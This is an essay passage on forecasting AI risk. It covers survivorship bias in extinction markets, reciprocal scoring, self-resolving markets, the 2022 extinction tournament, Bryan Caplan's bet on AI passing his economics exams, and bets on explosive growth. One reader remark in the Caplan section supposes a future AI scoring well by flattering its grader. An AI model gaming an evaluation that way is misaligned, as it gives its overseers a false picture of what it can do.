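But even an unbiased panel can give an answer that is too low. Suppose that in 2023 AI is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, or mild, with a 10 percent chance. The overall risk is then 50 percent. Of 100 such worlds, 50 survive: 5 where AI was dangerous and 45 where it was mild. If each surviving panel learns which kind of world it is in and reports the risk correctly, 5 panels say 90 percent and 45 say 10 percent, for an average of 18 percent. A trader who correctly puts the risk at 50 percent should therefore pay only 18 cents for a share that pays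 a dollar multiplied by the panel's figure.

The panel could avoid this by ignoring everything it had learned since 2023 and answering 50 percent. That seems to be what the question's wording requires, but traders have to guess whether people in 2100 will be able to set aside what they know.

Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign...* tries to correct the bias by adjusting a panel's estimate. The panel will describe the chance of survival with a beta distribution, a curve set by two numbers, alpha and beta. The average chance is alpha divided by their sum. When someone uses such a curve to estimate how often a coin lands heads, each head adds one to alpha. Humanity's survival counts as one head here, so the market subtracts one from the panel's alpha. If the panel began with alpha and beta both at 1, a 50 percent chance, survival would raise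 alpha to 2 and the chance to 67 percent, and the subtraction would return the chance to 50 percent.

That works if survival is the only thing the panel has learned. But by 2100, people will probably also know a lot about why AI turned out as it did. A panel sure that AI had always been mild might choose an alpha of 900 and a beta of 100, and subtracting one would change almost nothing. The average would still leave out most of the worlds where AI turned out to be dangerous. Only three people had traded on the question.

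### Records that only survivors can keep

The same selection affects anyone who checks a market's past accuracy. The usual check is calibration, which means that events a market prices at 20 percent should happen about 20 percent of the time. The record will always show zero extinctions, because nobody would be left to record one. A forecaster who always says 0 percent will therefore have a perfect record, while one who correctly says 20 percent will look too pessimistic.

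Her forecasts can still be well calibrated. If we could count every way the future might go, humanity would die out in 20 percent of those she gave a 20 percent chance. Survivorship changes who gets paid and what survivors can check, but it doesn't make her estimate wrong. The payment can then change what traders are willing to say. An unpaid forecaster has no such incentive to misstate her estimate, but survivors still can't check her record properly. In October 2025, 142 forecasters on Metaculus, which isn't a market, gave a 2 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI (will_aldred, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, 2024). If humanity is still here then, 2 percent will look like a good forecast even if the true risk was 30 percent.

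Survival is still some evidence. In the example with the panels, it cut the probability that AI was dangerous from 50 percent to 10. But if Manifold settles a dozen extinction questions as No on 1 January 2030, survival should count only once, because the people who bet on No will have been right about a single event.

Markets on questions other than extinction can have the same problem if the outcome affects our chances of survival. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and an even chance of killing everyone if it does. Out of 100 possible worlds, humanity would survive in 85, and AGI would have arrived in 15 of those, or about 18 percent. Survivors who judged the market by that rate would conclude that a price of 30 percent had been too high, even though it was correct.

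## Scoring forecasts that may never be checked

An organiser can pay people for forecasting extinction by basing their pay on other people's forecasts instead of on the outcome. Forecasters are paid within days or weeks, so it doesn't matter what money would be worth after a disaster. The hard part is making honest forecasting the best way to earn the money. If the organiser simply pays people for agreeing with each other, they can all collect by forecasting zero, whatever they believe.

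### Predicting the other team

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock have worked with several colleagues on a design called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser picks forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and her prize shrinks with the square of her error.

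They explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if they all give the same number. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If everyone expects the others to say zero, they can all say zero and win without doing any work. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does. They can win only by matching her, so if the prize is large enough, they do the modelling too.

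Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea with a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If all the forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

The argument breaks down when a forecaster thinks the other team is wrong. Suppose she cares about the truth, *t*, and loses α(*f* − *t*)² if her forecast *f* misses it. She also loses π(*f* − *m*)² in prize money if she misses the other team's median, *m*. Her best forecast is then

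*f* = (α × her estimate of *t* + π × her estimate of *m*)/(α + π).

If a forecaster thinks extinction is 8 percent likely, expects the other team to say 2 percent, and cares three times as much about the prize as about reporting the truth, she should report 3.5 percent. She reports her real belief only if she expects the other team to share it. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that everyone's evidence is unbiased and nobody starts with an opinion, so she does expect the other team to agree with her. That is a lot to assume about AI doom, where people have read the same arguments and reached very different conclusions.

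A similar problem is that a forecaster gains nothing by using evidence the other team has missed. Large teams make such misses less likely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Cheating is harder to rule out, because two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers. To discourage this, the organiser can keep the teams anonymous or use more than two.

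Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest asking forecasters to answer every long-range question and also predict the other team's answer. A forecaster who disagrees with the other team can then say so and still compete for the prize, and she finds out within days how well she predicted their answer. On extinction, though, the prize covers only that prediction, because nobody can reward her for being right about the event. The organiser has to trust that she forecast the event honestly.

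### Testing reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people ten questions about the last day of that month, on topics such as oil prices, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly divided these people into three groups. They also gave the questions to 17 superforecasters, who had placed in roughly the top 2 percent of earlier forecasting tournaments. The errors in the table are measured against the control group's average, in standard deviations, and lower is better.

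| Group | People | Who won the prizes | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | The five closest to what happened | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | The five closest to what happened | −0.87 | −0.82 |

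For people's best guesses, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both clearly beat the control group. Each person also gave a range that they thought the result had a 5 percent chance of falling below and a 5 percent chance of falling above. On these ranges, the group scored on outcomes did somewhat better than the reciprocal scoring group (p = 0.03). The prizes seem to have motivated similar effort in both groups. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the survey under reciprocal scoring, 41 when scored on outcomes and 37 in the control group.

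This is good evidence that people work honestly when they have to match a skilled panel. But the panel in this experiment was competing to predict real outcomes that would be known within a month, and a panel on extinction has no such incentive to be honest. The experiment's questions also had long public records to consult, such as past temperatures and share prices, while extinction has none.

A tournament in August 2020 came closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. Nobody can observe the effect of a policy that was never adopted, so Karger and colleagues paid each forecaster according to how close her forecasts were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation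 of 0.83 for 2020. Both expected the largest reduction in deaths from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order.

Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It was less favorable to stay-at-home orders, though the orders in those studies were often looser than the one in the tournament.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two independent teams of excellent forecasters can evidently agree closely on which policies work and still badly underestimate how many people will die.

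Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15 percent. Seven respondents said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate, and four had expected the other team to be biased. The formula predicts these problems, and they appeared even though the forecasters had little reason to distrust each other on this question.

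### A market that its last trader settles

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that pays traders by comparing their forecasts with a later one. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with her private information, and reports a new probability. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last trader's forecast, made after seeing all the others, is used in place of the outcome.

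If a trader moves the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*, and the last trader says *r*, she earns

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Suppose the forecast of extinction stands at 2 percent, a trader raises it to 10 percent, and the last trader says 8 percent. The first trader earns 0.08 ln(10/2) + 0.92 ln(90/98), which is about 0.05. She would have earned slightly more by saying 8 percent and nothing by leaving the forecast at 2 percent. If she had raised it to 30 percent, she would have lost about 0.09. The organiser can multiply these amounts by any sum of money to set the payments.

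A trader can't know what the last trader will report, so her best strategy is to report the average of what she expects that trader to say. If she is honest and later traders believe her, that average is her own belief. For example, if she thinks the risk is 8 percent but expects future evidence to raise her estimate to 12 percent on average, she should already think it is 12 percent.

A trader can still earn more by exaggerating, because the last trader sees her report. Suppose she believes the probability is 8 percent but reports 20, and this persuades the last trader to report 15. She then earns about 0.17, more than three times what she would have earned if both had reported 8. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the last few traders, whose reports would have the most influence on the final forecast. Everyone else reports early enough that other people's evidence outweighs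 a false report.

The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose everyone has a private clue that is right 80 percent of the time. According to the paper's formula, 21 later traders are enough to guarantee that the final forecast she expects stays within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60 percent of the time, the guarantee requires 149 later traders. Even one percentage point is a large error when the question is whether the risk of extinction is 2 percent or 3 percent.

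### When honesty stops paying

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later traders, honesty is an equilibrium, which means that nobody gains by lying if she expects everyone else to be honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, don't mind risk and share a common prior, which means that any two of them with the same evidence would reach the same probability. Different clues must lead to different probabilities, so that later traders can work out from a report what the person knew. Every clue must carry a minimum amount of information, but none can be close to conclusive. The clues must also be independent of each other once we know whether the event will happen.

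Independence is easy to violate. Suppose the market starts at 2 percent, and ten traders have all read the same article, which should double the odds of extinction. Counted once, the article raises the probability to about 4 percent. If each trader mistakes the others' reports for new evidence, the odds double ten times and the forecast reaches 95 percent. Because the last trader makes the same mistake, the market rewards everyone who made it.

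A common prior doesn't protect traders from a shared bias. If they all start out too complacent about AI, they can report honestly and still produce a forecast that is too low, which the last trader would then confirm.

Traders could also settle on an obvious number, such as 5 percent, and repeat it whatever they know. Repeating a forecast earns nothing, so they would all do better if everyone were honest. But once everyone is repeating the number, no single trader can profit by changing it, because the last trader will also say 5 percent. The proof also ignores the time that research takes, and some traders may prefer earning nothing to doing that work.

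Bayesian Investor's *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) warns of deliberate manipulation. If 5 of 100 traders want to push the forecast in one direction, there is about a 5 percent chance that one of them will trade last and determine everyone's pay. That is better than in a market that settles on its own closing price, where a determined manipulator might simply set the price. The post also questions whether traders will be truthful when they know for certain that the real outcome will never affect their pay.

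*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is even more sceptical, and calls a self-resolving market a bubble without any fundamental value. Researchers once ran a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid traders according to the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to be right about 75 percent of the findings, but the paper dismisses this as evidence for self-resolving markets because the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market, and so had the usual reasons to bet on the truth.

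That leaves the design with a proof but little direct evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves name empirical tests as the most important next step.

This approach, like the Manifold question that ends early, depends largely on whether later traders will know more. Bayesian Investor accepts that the market would be poor at predicting an AI that gives no warning, but thinks it more likely that weak evidence will accumulate, for example about how quickly AI improves and how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals. That would give today's forecasters a reason to anticipate what better-informed people will think.

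### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to use reciprocal scoring on extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, ran it from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and debate. The experts came from several fields related to human survival, not only AI.

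Nobody could win money for correctly predicting extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money rewarded participants for persuading others with good arguments, for predicting smaller events on the way to extinction, such as a limited nuclear exchange, or for guessing what other participants would say. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, gave people a reason to understand the views of those they disagreed with.

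At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. The participants had debated for months and exchanged millions of words, with money on offer for changing people's minds, but the two groups hadn't converged. The organisers called this the most puzzling scientific question the tournament had raised.

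The disagreement is also a problem for self-resolving markets. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with a common prior can't go on disagreeing once they all know each other's probabilities. So if the participants understood each other's forecasts and believed them to be sincere, at least some of them were irrational or had started from different priors. Either would violate the conditions for honest reporting.

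Suppose these two groups traded in such a market, and each trader thought the last person was equally likely to come from either group and would stick to their own view. The average final forecast would be about 1.7 percent, so superforecasters and experts would both earn most by reporting 1.7 percent, which neither group believes, and an observer might mistake the result for a consensus.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Some evidence links this skill to accuracy on short-range questions, which is a reason to take the lower figures more seriously. But people often assume that others think as they do, which makes the median easier to predict for anyone whose own view is close to it. The organisers' follow-up, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk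 Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, so it is little help in choosing between the two groups.

If everyone had settled on 1 percent instead, each other's answers would have been easier to predict, and their reciprocal scores would have improved. Their agreement would have been progress if one side had found a mistake in the other's reasoning, but the scores would have improved just as much if people had merely grown tired of arguing or had all accepted the same bad argument. Karger and colleagues concede in their 2022 paper that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth and may come from shared misconceptions. Reciprocal scoring can show that well-informed people agree about the risk of extinction, but they could all be wrong, as the COVID-19 forecasters were about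 the number of deaths.

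## Caplan's bet that AI would fail his economics exams

A bet on what AI can do is much easier to settle than a bet on doom. In January 2023, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would be able to get As on his economics exams within six years. He had given an AI an A by the end of March.

### A D in labour economics

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before the bet, and many of Caplan's friends were giddy about it. Tabarrok told him that AIs could already do better than most of their economics students. Caplan expected ChatGPT to earn a C−, the grade he normally gives students who repeat relevant slogans without showing much understanding. He tested it on the midterm from his autumn 2022 labour economics class, and it scored 31 out of 100, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

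The exam had six statements to mark true or false and explain, each worth 10 points. Only 2 of those points were for choosing true or false correctly. It also had two short-answer questions worth 20 points each. A score of 60 was enough for an A, and 25 to 34 was a D.

Caplan concluded that Tabarrok was wrong, and he became more suspicious that enthusiasts were showing only an AI's best output. DALL-E, an image generator, had disappointed him earlier when it failed to draw simple panels for his next graphic novel. He accepted that readers might think him biased because he knew which answers came from the AI, but he already had an answer key and a curve from grading his students.

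The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought GPT's D was astonishing. He compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive because it wins only 3 games in 10. Caplan granted that the D was impressive in some sense but couldn't get excited about it. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett recalled that ten years earlier an AI usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics exam question, let alone a correct one. While Caplan was judging how good the software was, Barnett was looking at how fast it was improving, and he proposed a bet on whether AI would keep doing badly on Caplan's exams.

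### The terms

Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* Barnett chooses the AI, and Caplan must give it his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI takes each exam only once. Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's, and an A− counts as an A. If the AI gets an A on at least five of the six exams, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise, Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid him in advance.

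If Barnett suspects that an exam was flawed or the grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept. The judge can throw out the exam and replace it with Caplan's previous midterm, but the terms don't mention changing a grade. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is canceled and Barnett gets his money back. If either man dies or becomes too incapacitated to carry out the terms, Caplan's side keeps the $500.

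Caplan writes and grades the exams, and he loses money if the AI does well. But he can't easily set questions designed to make the AI fail, because his students have to answer them too.

Caplan paid first in his doom bets, but in this one Barnett, who expects fast progress in AI, pays first. The bet didn't need prepayment, because Barnett could enjoy his winnings in 2029 as easily as Caplan could. Paying early mainly protects Caplan from default, while Barnett has to trust Caplan to pay if Barnett wins.

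The wording is unclear about whether Barnett gets his stake back on top of the $500 if he wins. If he received only the $500, he couldn't profit, since he would have paid the same amount in 2023 to receive it in 2029. The sensible reading is that he would receive $1,000.

Even on that reading, the bet favours Caplan more than it seems to. At a return of 5 percent a year, before inflation, $500 grows to $670 in six years. Barnett is giving up $670 in 2029 for a chance of $1,000, so he breaks even on average if the AI has a 67 percent chance of passing. Caplan, who has the use of the $500 in the meantime, profits on average if the chance is lower. According to the terms, Barnett is already compensated for expected inflation, though no method is given. But the repayment is a fixed number of dollars, and Caplan later observed that inflation was eroding its real value.

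### GPT-4 takes the same exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Collin Gray, a reader of Caplan's newsletter, gave it the labour economics midterm, and Caplan announced in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that it had scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to grade it as nitpickily as Caplan, and gave GPT-4 a score of 66.

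| Question, with points available | ChatGPT, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Caplan | GPT-4, graded by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Paul Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Steven Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
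| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and workers' productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

The question about mechanics asked students to suppose that the government starts licensing car mechanics without improving their work, and to say whether mechanics' wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while customers want repairs as much as before. GPT-4 answered not necessarily, partly because customers may not want to pay more for work of the same quality. Caplan gave it 3 points and said it had failed to apply basic supply and demand.

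That is fair, because scarcity can push up a price even if the product is no better. But a reader of Barnett's post objected to the word "definitely", because the number of mechanics may not fall at all if the licence is very easy to get. GPT-4's answer in Barnett's run had included much the same argument, and Barnett gave it 2 points.

The two graders marked different answers, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. On the credit-market question, GPT-4 chose "false" in Gray's run and "true" in Barnett's. The result of a single attempt therefore depends partly on luck, and the AI gets only one attempt at each exam in the bet. But the A for this exam looks secure. Caplan's most generous mark was probably the 17 for the minimum-wage question, and replacing it with Barnett's 8 would still leave a total of 64.

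### Checking for leaked answers

Caplan's January post had included the questions and his suggested answers, so he suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on them. Knowledgeable friends assured him that the training data was no newer than before. He checked anyway by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a course he had never taught before, on economic problems and public policy. Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published on 3 April, that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. A score of 50 was enough for an A.

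In one question, a million life-years would be lost to a pandemic if the government did nothing, and 200,000 if it acted decisively. Acting would lower everyone's quality of life by 1 percent for a year. The task was to find how large the population must be before acting does more harm than good. GPT-4 got full marks for working out that acting saves 800,000 life-years but loses 0.01 life-years per person, so the threshold is 80 million people.

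Some readers thought the exam mostly tested agreement with Caplan. On one question, GPT-4 lost 5 of 15 points for a cautious answer about whether a charitable donor should fund a universal basic income. Caplan complained that GPT-4 had missed that the real point of running an experiment first was to convince believers that the policy was misguided. One reader said Caplan was docking points for disagreeing with his politics. Another thought the next generation of AI might do well on tests by predicting how to flatter the grader.

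The complaint is partly fair, since two of the six questions explicitly ask what Caplan thinks. But it can't explain the pandemic answer, which takes only arithmetic. Students also learn what their lecturer wants to read. The complaint matters even less for the bet, because Barnett only needs Caplan to award the As.

### Landsburg's exam

On 4 April, the day after Caplan published the second A, Steven Landsburg, the University of Rochester economist whose views on immigration appear in Caplan's exam, announced a very different result. He had given ChatGPT questions from recent finals in his second-year course, and he reported that it scored zero (Landsburg, *ChatGPT fails economics*, 2023). Readers suggested that he try the newer GPT-4, which he reported scored 4 out of 90 (Landsburg, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, 2023).

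In one of Landsburg's questions, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears. An apple and a pear have the same price, and you would enjoy either equally. Which should you buy if you care about society as a whole? GPT-4 recommended the pear on the grounds that competitive markets are efficient. Landsburg's answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more apple, while competition brings the price of a pear down to the cost of producing one more pear. Since the prices are equal, the apple must use fewer resources.

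In many of his questions, a familiar lesson, such as that monopoly is inefficient, likewise suggests an answer that turns out to be wrong when you work through the reasoning. One reader said that GPT-4 was good at sounding like an economist but fell for every logical trap. Caplan's labour exam relied more on knowing the course readings and explaining standard arguments. GPT-4 got full marks on that exam for stating what Krugman and Landsburg believe, but only 3 for the mechanics question, which students have to reason out.

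Landsburg was also a strict grader. He gave no credit for correctly calculating profit because students should know how to do that before they enter the course. His own answers had flaws. One question asked how many families would leave a town if its grocery shops merged into a monopoly, and he said four. He later corrected the monopoly price to $7.50 and noted that he had left out a piece of information his students had received. At the corrected price, his method implies that all 20 families would leave. GPT-4's answer was still wrong, because it had the monopoly selling groceries at cost.

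Geerling, Mateer and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*, gave ChatGPT a standardised American test of introductory economics. It ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students finishing the course. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Gans's model of "artificial jagged intelligence", in which an AI can excel at one task and be confidently wrong at another that looks almost the same. Caplan's A therefore showed that GPT-4 could pass his exams, but not that it had mastered undergraduate economics.

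No later score on Landsburg's exam seems to be well known. At the time, a reader who tried Google's Bard thought it did better on some questions, though probably not well enough to pass. A high score from a current model would prove little, because the questions and answers have been on Landsburg's blog since 2023. To test one properly, he would have to write new questions, as Caplan did.

Newer models have done well on unpublished problems in another subject. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, reports a test of 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics, each of which might take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right, for an average of under $3 a problem. Physics isn't economics, but it would be surprising if a model that can do this still fell into most of Landsburg's traps.

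### No concession so far

In March 2023, Caplan wrote that he wasn't conceding because he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. A few weeks later, in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), he said it was reasonable to forecast that he would lose.

Caplan seems never to have announced that he conceded the bet or paid Barnett. In 2020 he promised on Econlib to update a public list of his bets whenever one was resolved. In January 2025, Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described him as never having lost a public bet. The following month, Manifold traders put his chance of winning the exam bet at 7 percent, on a question listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Caplan didn't mention the exams when he announced his second doom bet in April 2026.

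He isn't breaking his word by waiting, because the two As came from informal tests of one exam each and the bet requires six exams. Barnett wrote in March 2023 that he wasn't yet sure GPT-4 was good enough to win. The formal test can happen any time before the deadline, and a better model would improve his chances. By now, though, Barnett probably has little to gain from waiting longer, while the fixed repayment loses value over time and Caplan's side keeps the money if anything happens to either man.

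Caplan has no financial reason to concede early. If he would owe Barnett $1,000 for losing, a 10 to 15 percent chance of not having to pay is worth $100 to $150. Some people concede anyway. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet in 2026 about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. But Caplan did publish his new odds within weeks of GPT-4's release, and readers learned more about his beliefs from those odds than they would have from a concession alone.

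### The 95 percent base rate

Caplan argued from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases. He estimated that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and saw no good reason to treat AI as an exception. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people overrate the importance of whatever is on their minds.

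A reader of *AI Bet!* replied that someone who applies this rule will be right at least 95 percent of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world. That makes the rule a poor way to spot breakthroughs, but it could still be profitable for betting. At a 95 percent success rate, someone who bet $500 at even odds against each of 20 technologies would expect to win 19 bets and lose one, for a profit of $9,000.

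The rule doesn't fit this bet, though. It concerns technologies that fall short of what people promise, and Barnett hadn't bet that AI would live up to the hype. If AI learned to get straight As and then did almost nothing for the economy, it would be another overhyped technology, but Caplan would still owe Barnett the money. So we can infer very little from the 95 percent about how likely an AI was to pass his exams.

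A more relevant class might have been earlier tests that AI did badly on at first. Caplan would have had to ask how long AI usually took to go from a poor score to a good one. One of his readers made roughly this point under the post about the D, noting that a few years earlier, an AI taking the SAT, an American college admissions test, had seemed almost laughable.

Even a well-chosen base rate needs to be adjusted for evidence about the particular case. Suppose 5 percent of hyped technologies succeed, and the successes are ten times as likely as the failures to improve as quickly as language models had by January 2023. Seeing such improvement raises the odds of success from 5:95 to 50:95, and the probability from 5 percent to about 34 percent. The tenfold figure is invented, but Caplan seems to have made little adjustment of this kind. He had seen several people exaggerate what AI could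 do, and he told The Guardian that he figured the exaggeration was ongoing.

After GPT-4's first A, Caplan wrote that base rates had clearly failed him. One failure doesn't discredit base rates in general, since a rule that is right 95 percent of the time should fail about once in 20 cases. His timetable is better evidence of what went wrong. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. GPT-4 got its A almost six years before the deadline.

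### What an even mix of As and Bs implies

If each exam is like a coin toss between an A and a B, six exams have 64 equally likely sets of results. Barnett wins in seven of them, the one with six As and the six with exactly five, so his chance of winning is 7/64, or about 11 percent. On that calculation, even odds were an excellent deal for Caplan.

But the calculation assumes that the exams are independent, and they aren't, because the same AI takes all six, the material is related, and the same person grades them. Suppose Caplan thought AI in 2029 was equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. He would still expect As on half the exams. But a strong AI would get at least five As 89 percent of the time and a weak one almost never, so Barnett's overall chance of winning would be about 44 percent.

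Caplan's forecast therefore fits almost any view of the bet, from a safe win to nearly a toss-up, depending on whether he was confident that AI would be mediocre or just unsure how good it would be. If he was unsure, he still had a reason to bet, but a much weaker one.

Caplan's revised odds give Barnett an 85 to 90 percent chance of winning. By the same arithmetic, that implies about a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, if the exams are independent. So in less than three months, Caplan went from expecting an even mix of As and Bs in 2029 to expecting As on almost every exam.

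### Do exam grades matter?

Another reader of *AI Bet!* expected AI to be extremely useful but hesitated to take Barnett's side, because passing exams has little economic value and developers might not bother to train for it. The reader would rather have bet on AI writing marketing copy or television scripts. GPT-4 did well on Caplan's exams within months, so the worry about training was misplaced, but the worry about economic value is more serious.

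The bet puts Caplan in an awkward position because he argued in *The Case Against Education* that most of the economic reward for schooling comes from signalling. In this view, employers take a good degree as evidence that a graduate is intelligent, hard-working and willing to do what is expected, even if she never uses what she studied. One reader teased him by saying that studies show little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need on the job.

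An A is a worse signal when it comes from an AI. A student who gets one has usually also turned up for months, met deadlines and learned from her mistakes, and an employer can expect her to keep doing so. A chatbot can produce the same answers without being able to do any of that. The exam is direct evidence only that the chatbot can answer written questions about economics, and Landsburg's results suggest that even this ability depended heavily on which questions were asked.

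Caplan's exams were still a reasonable test of the claim that had annoyed him. Tabarrok had said that AI was better at economics than most of their students, and the two of them use grades to measure that. Judging by Caplan's evidence, Tabarrok was wrong about ChatGPT in January but would have been right about GPT-4 in March.

Evidence about real economic work is harder to collect. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. The council's work is a much closer test of economic usefulness than a midterm, and Furman knows that work. But his claim is an opinion offered with almost no data, whereas Caplan's exams produced a numerical score. Furman says an earlier version drew a generally negative reaction, including from former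 colleagues. He also separates what the council used to do from the harder question of what it should do in future.

Caplan told The Guardian that GPT-4's progress probably meant bigger economic effects sooner than he had expected, but he had expected so little that the effects could be ten times as large and still not be huge. He argued that even impressive inventions usually take decades to matter much, citing the telephone, which appeared in the 1870s but took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan compares AI to electricity and the internet, and bets on economic output instead of grades.

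## Bets on economic growth in place of bets on doom

Caplan has bet twice that AI won't transform the world economy within about 20 years. Neither bet requires anyone to pay in advance, because the winner can expect to be paid whether or not the economy booms. A sceptic who loses a bet on growth also has to pay, unlike an optimist who loses an ordinary bet on extinction.

People who fear AI and people who welcome it can take the same side of these bets. Many in both groups expect machines to do most human work and disagree mainly about what will happen to humans afterwards. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. If the economy does change as dramatically as he suspects, he wins his bet with Caplan whether the change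 is good or bad.

### Three bets and their terms

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defined explosive growth as annual growth of more than 30 percent in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Barnett used that threshold in his 2023 bets with Ted Sanders and Caplan. In August 2026, five people made a bet with a lower threshold that covered only the United States. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andrew Ho took the sceptical side against Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. Output figures in the table are adjusted for inflation.

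| | Barnett against Caplan | Karnofsky against Caplan | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen for the first side to win | World output exceeds its earlier yearly peak by more than 30% | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it | US output per head is at least 15% above its peak of a year or more earlier |
| Deadline | 1 January 2043 | End of 2044 | Last quarter of 2033 |
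| First side's stake | $500 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| Sceptics' stake | $2,000 | $5,000 | $240,000 |
| Implied probability | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Stakes rise with | American share prices | Consumer prices | Consumer prices |

Barnett's case for explosive growth is that companies can build computers and copy software much faster than people can raise children. A workforce of AIs could therefore grow very quickly and improve its own abilities as it grew. Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, replied that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way, the worst of them political. He asked how world output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. But Barnett needs output to rise by only just over 30 percent. One of Caplan's readers suggested that other countries could outcompete those that refused to loosen their rules.

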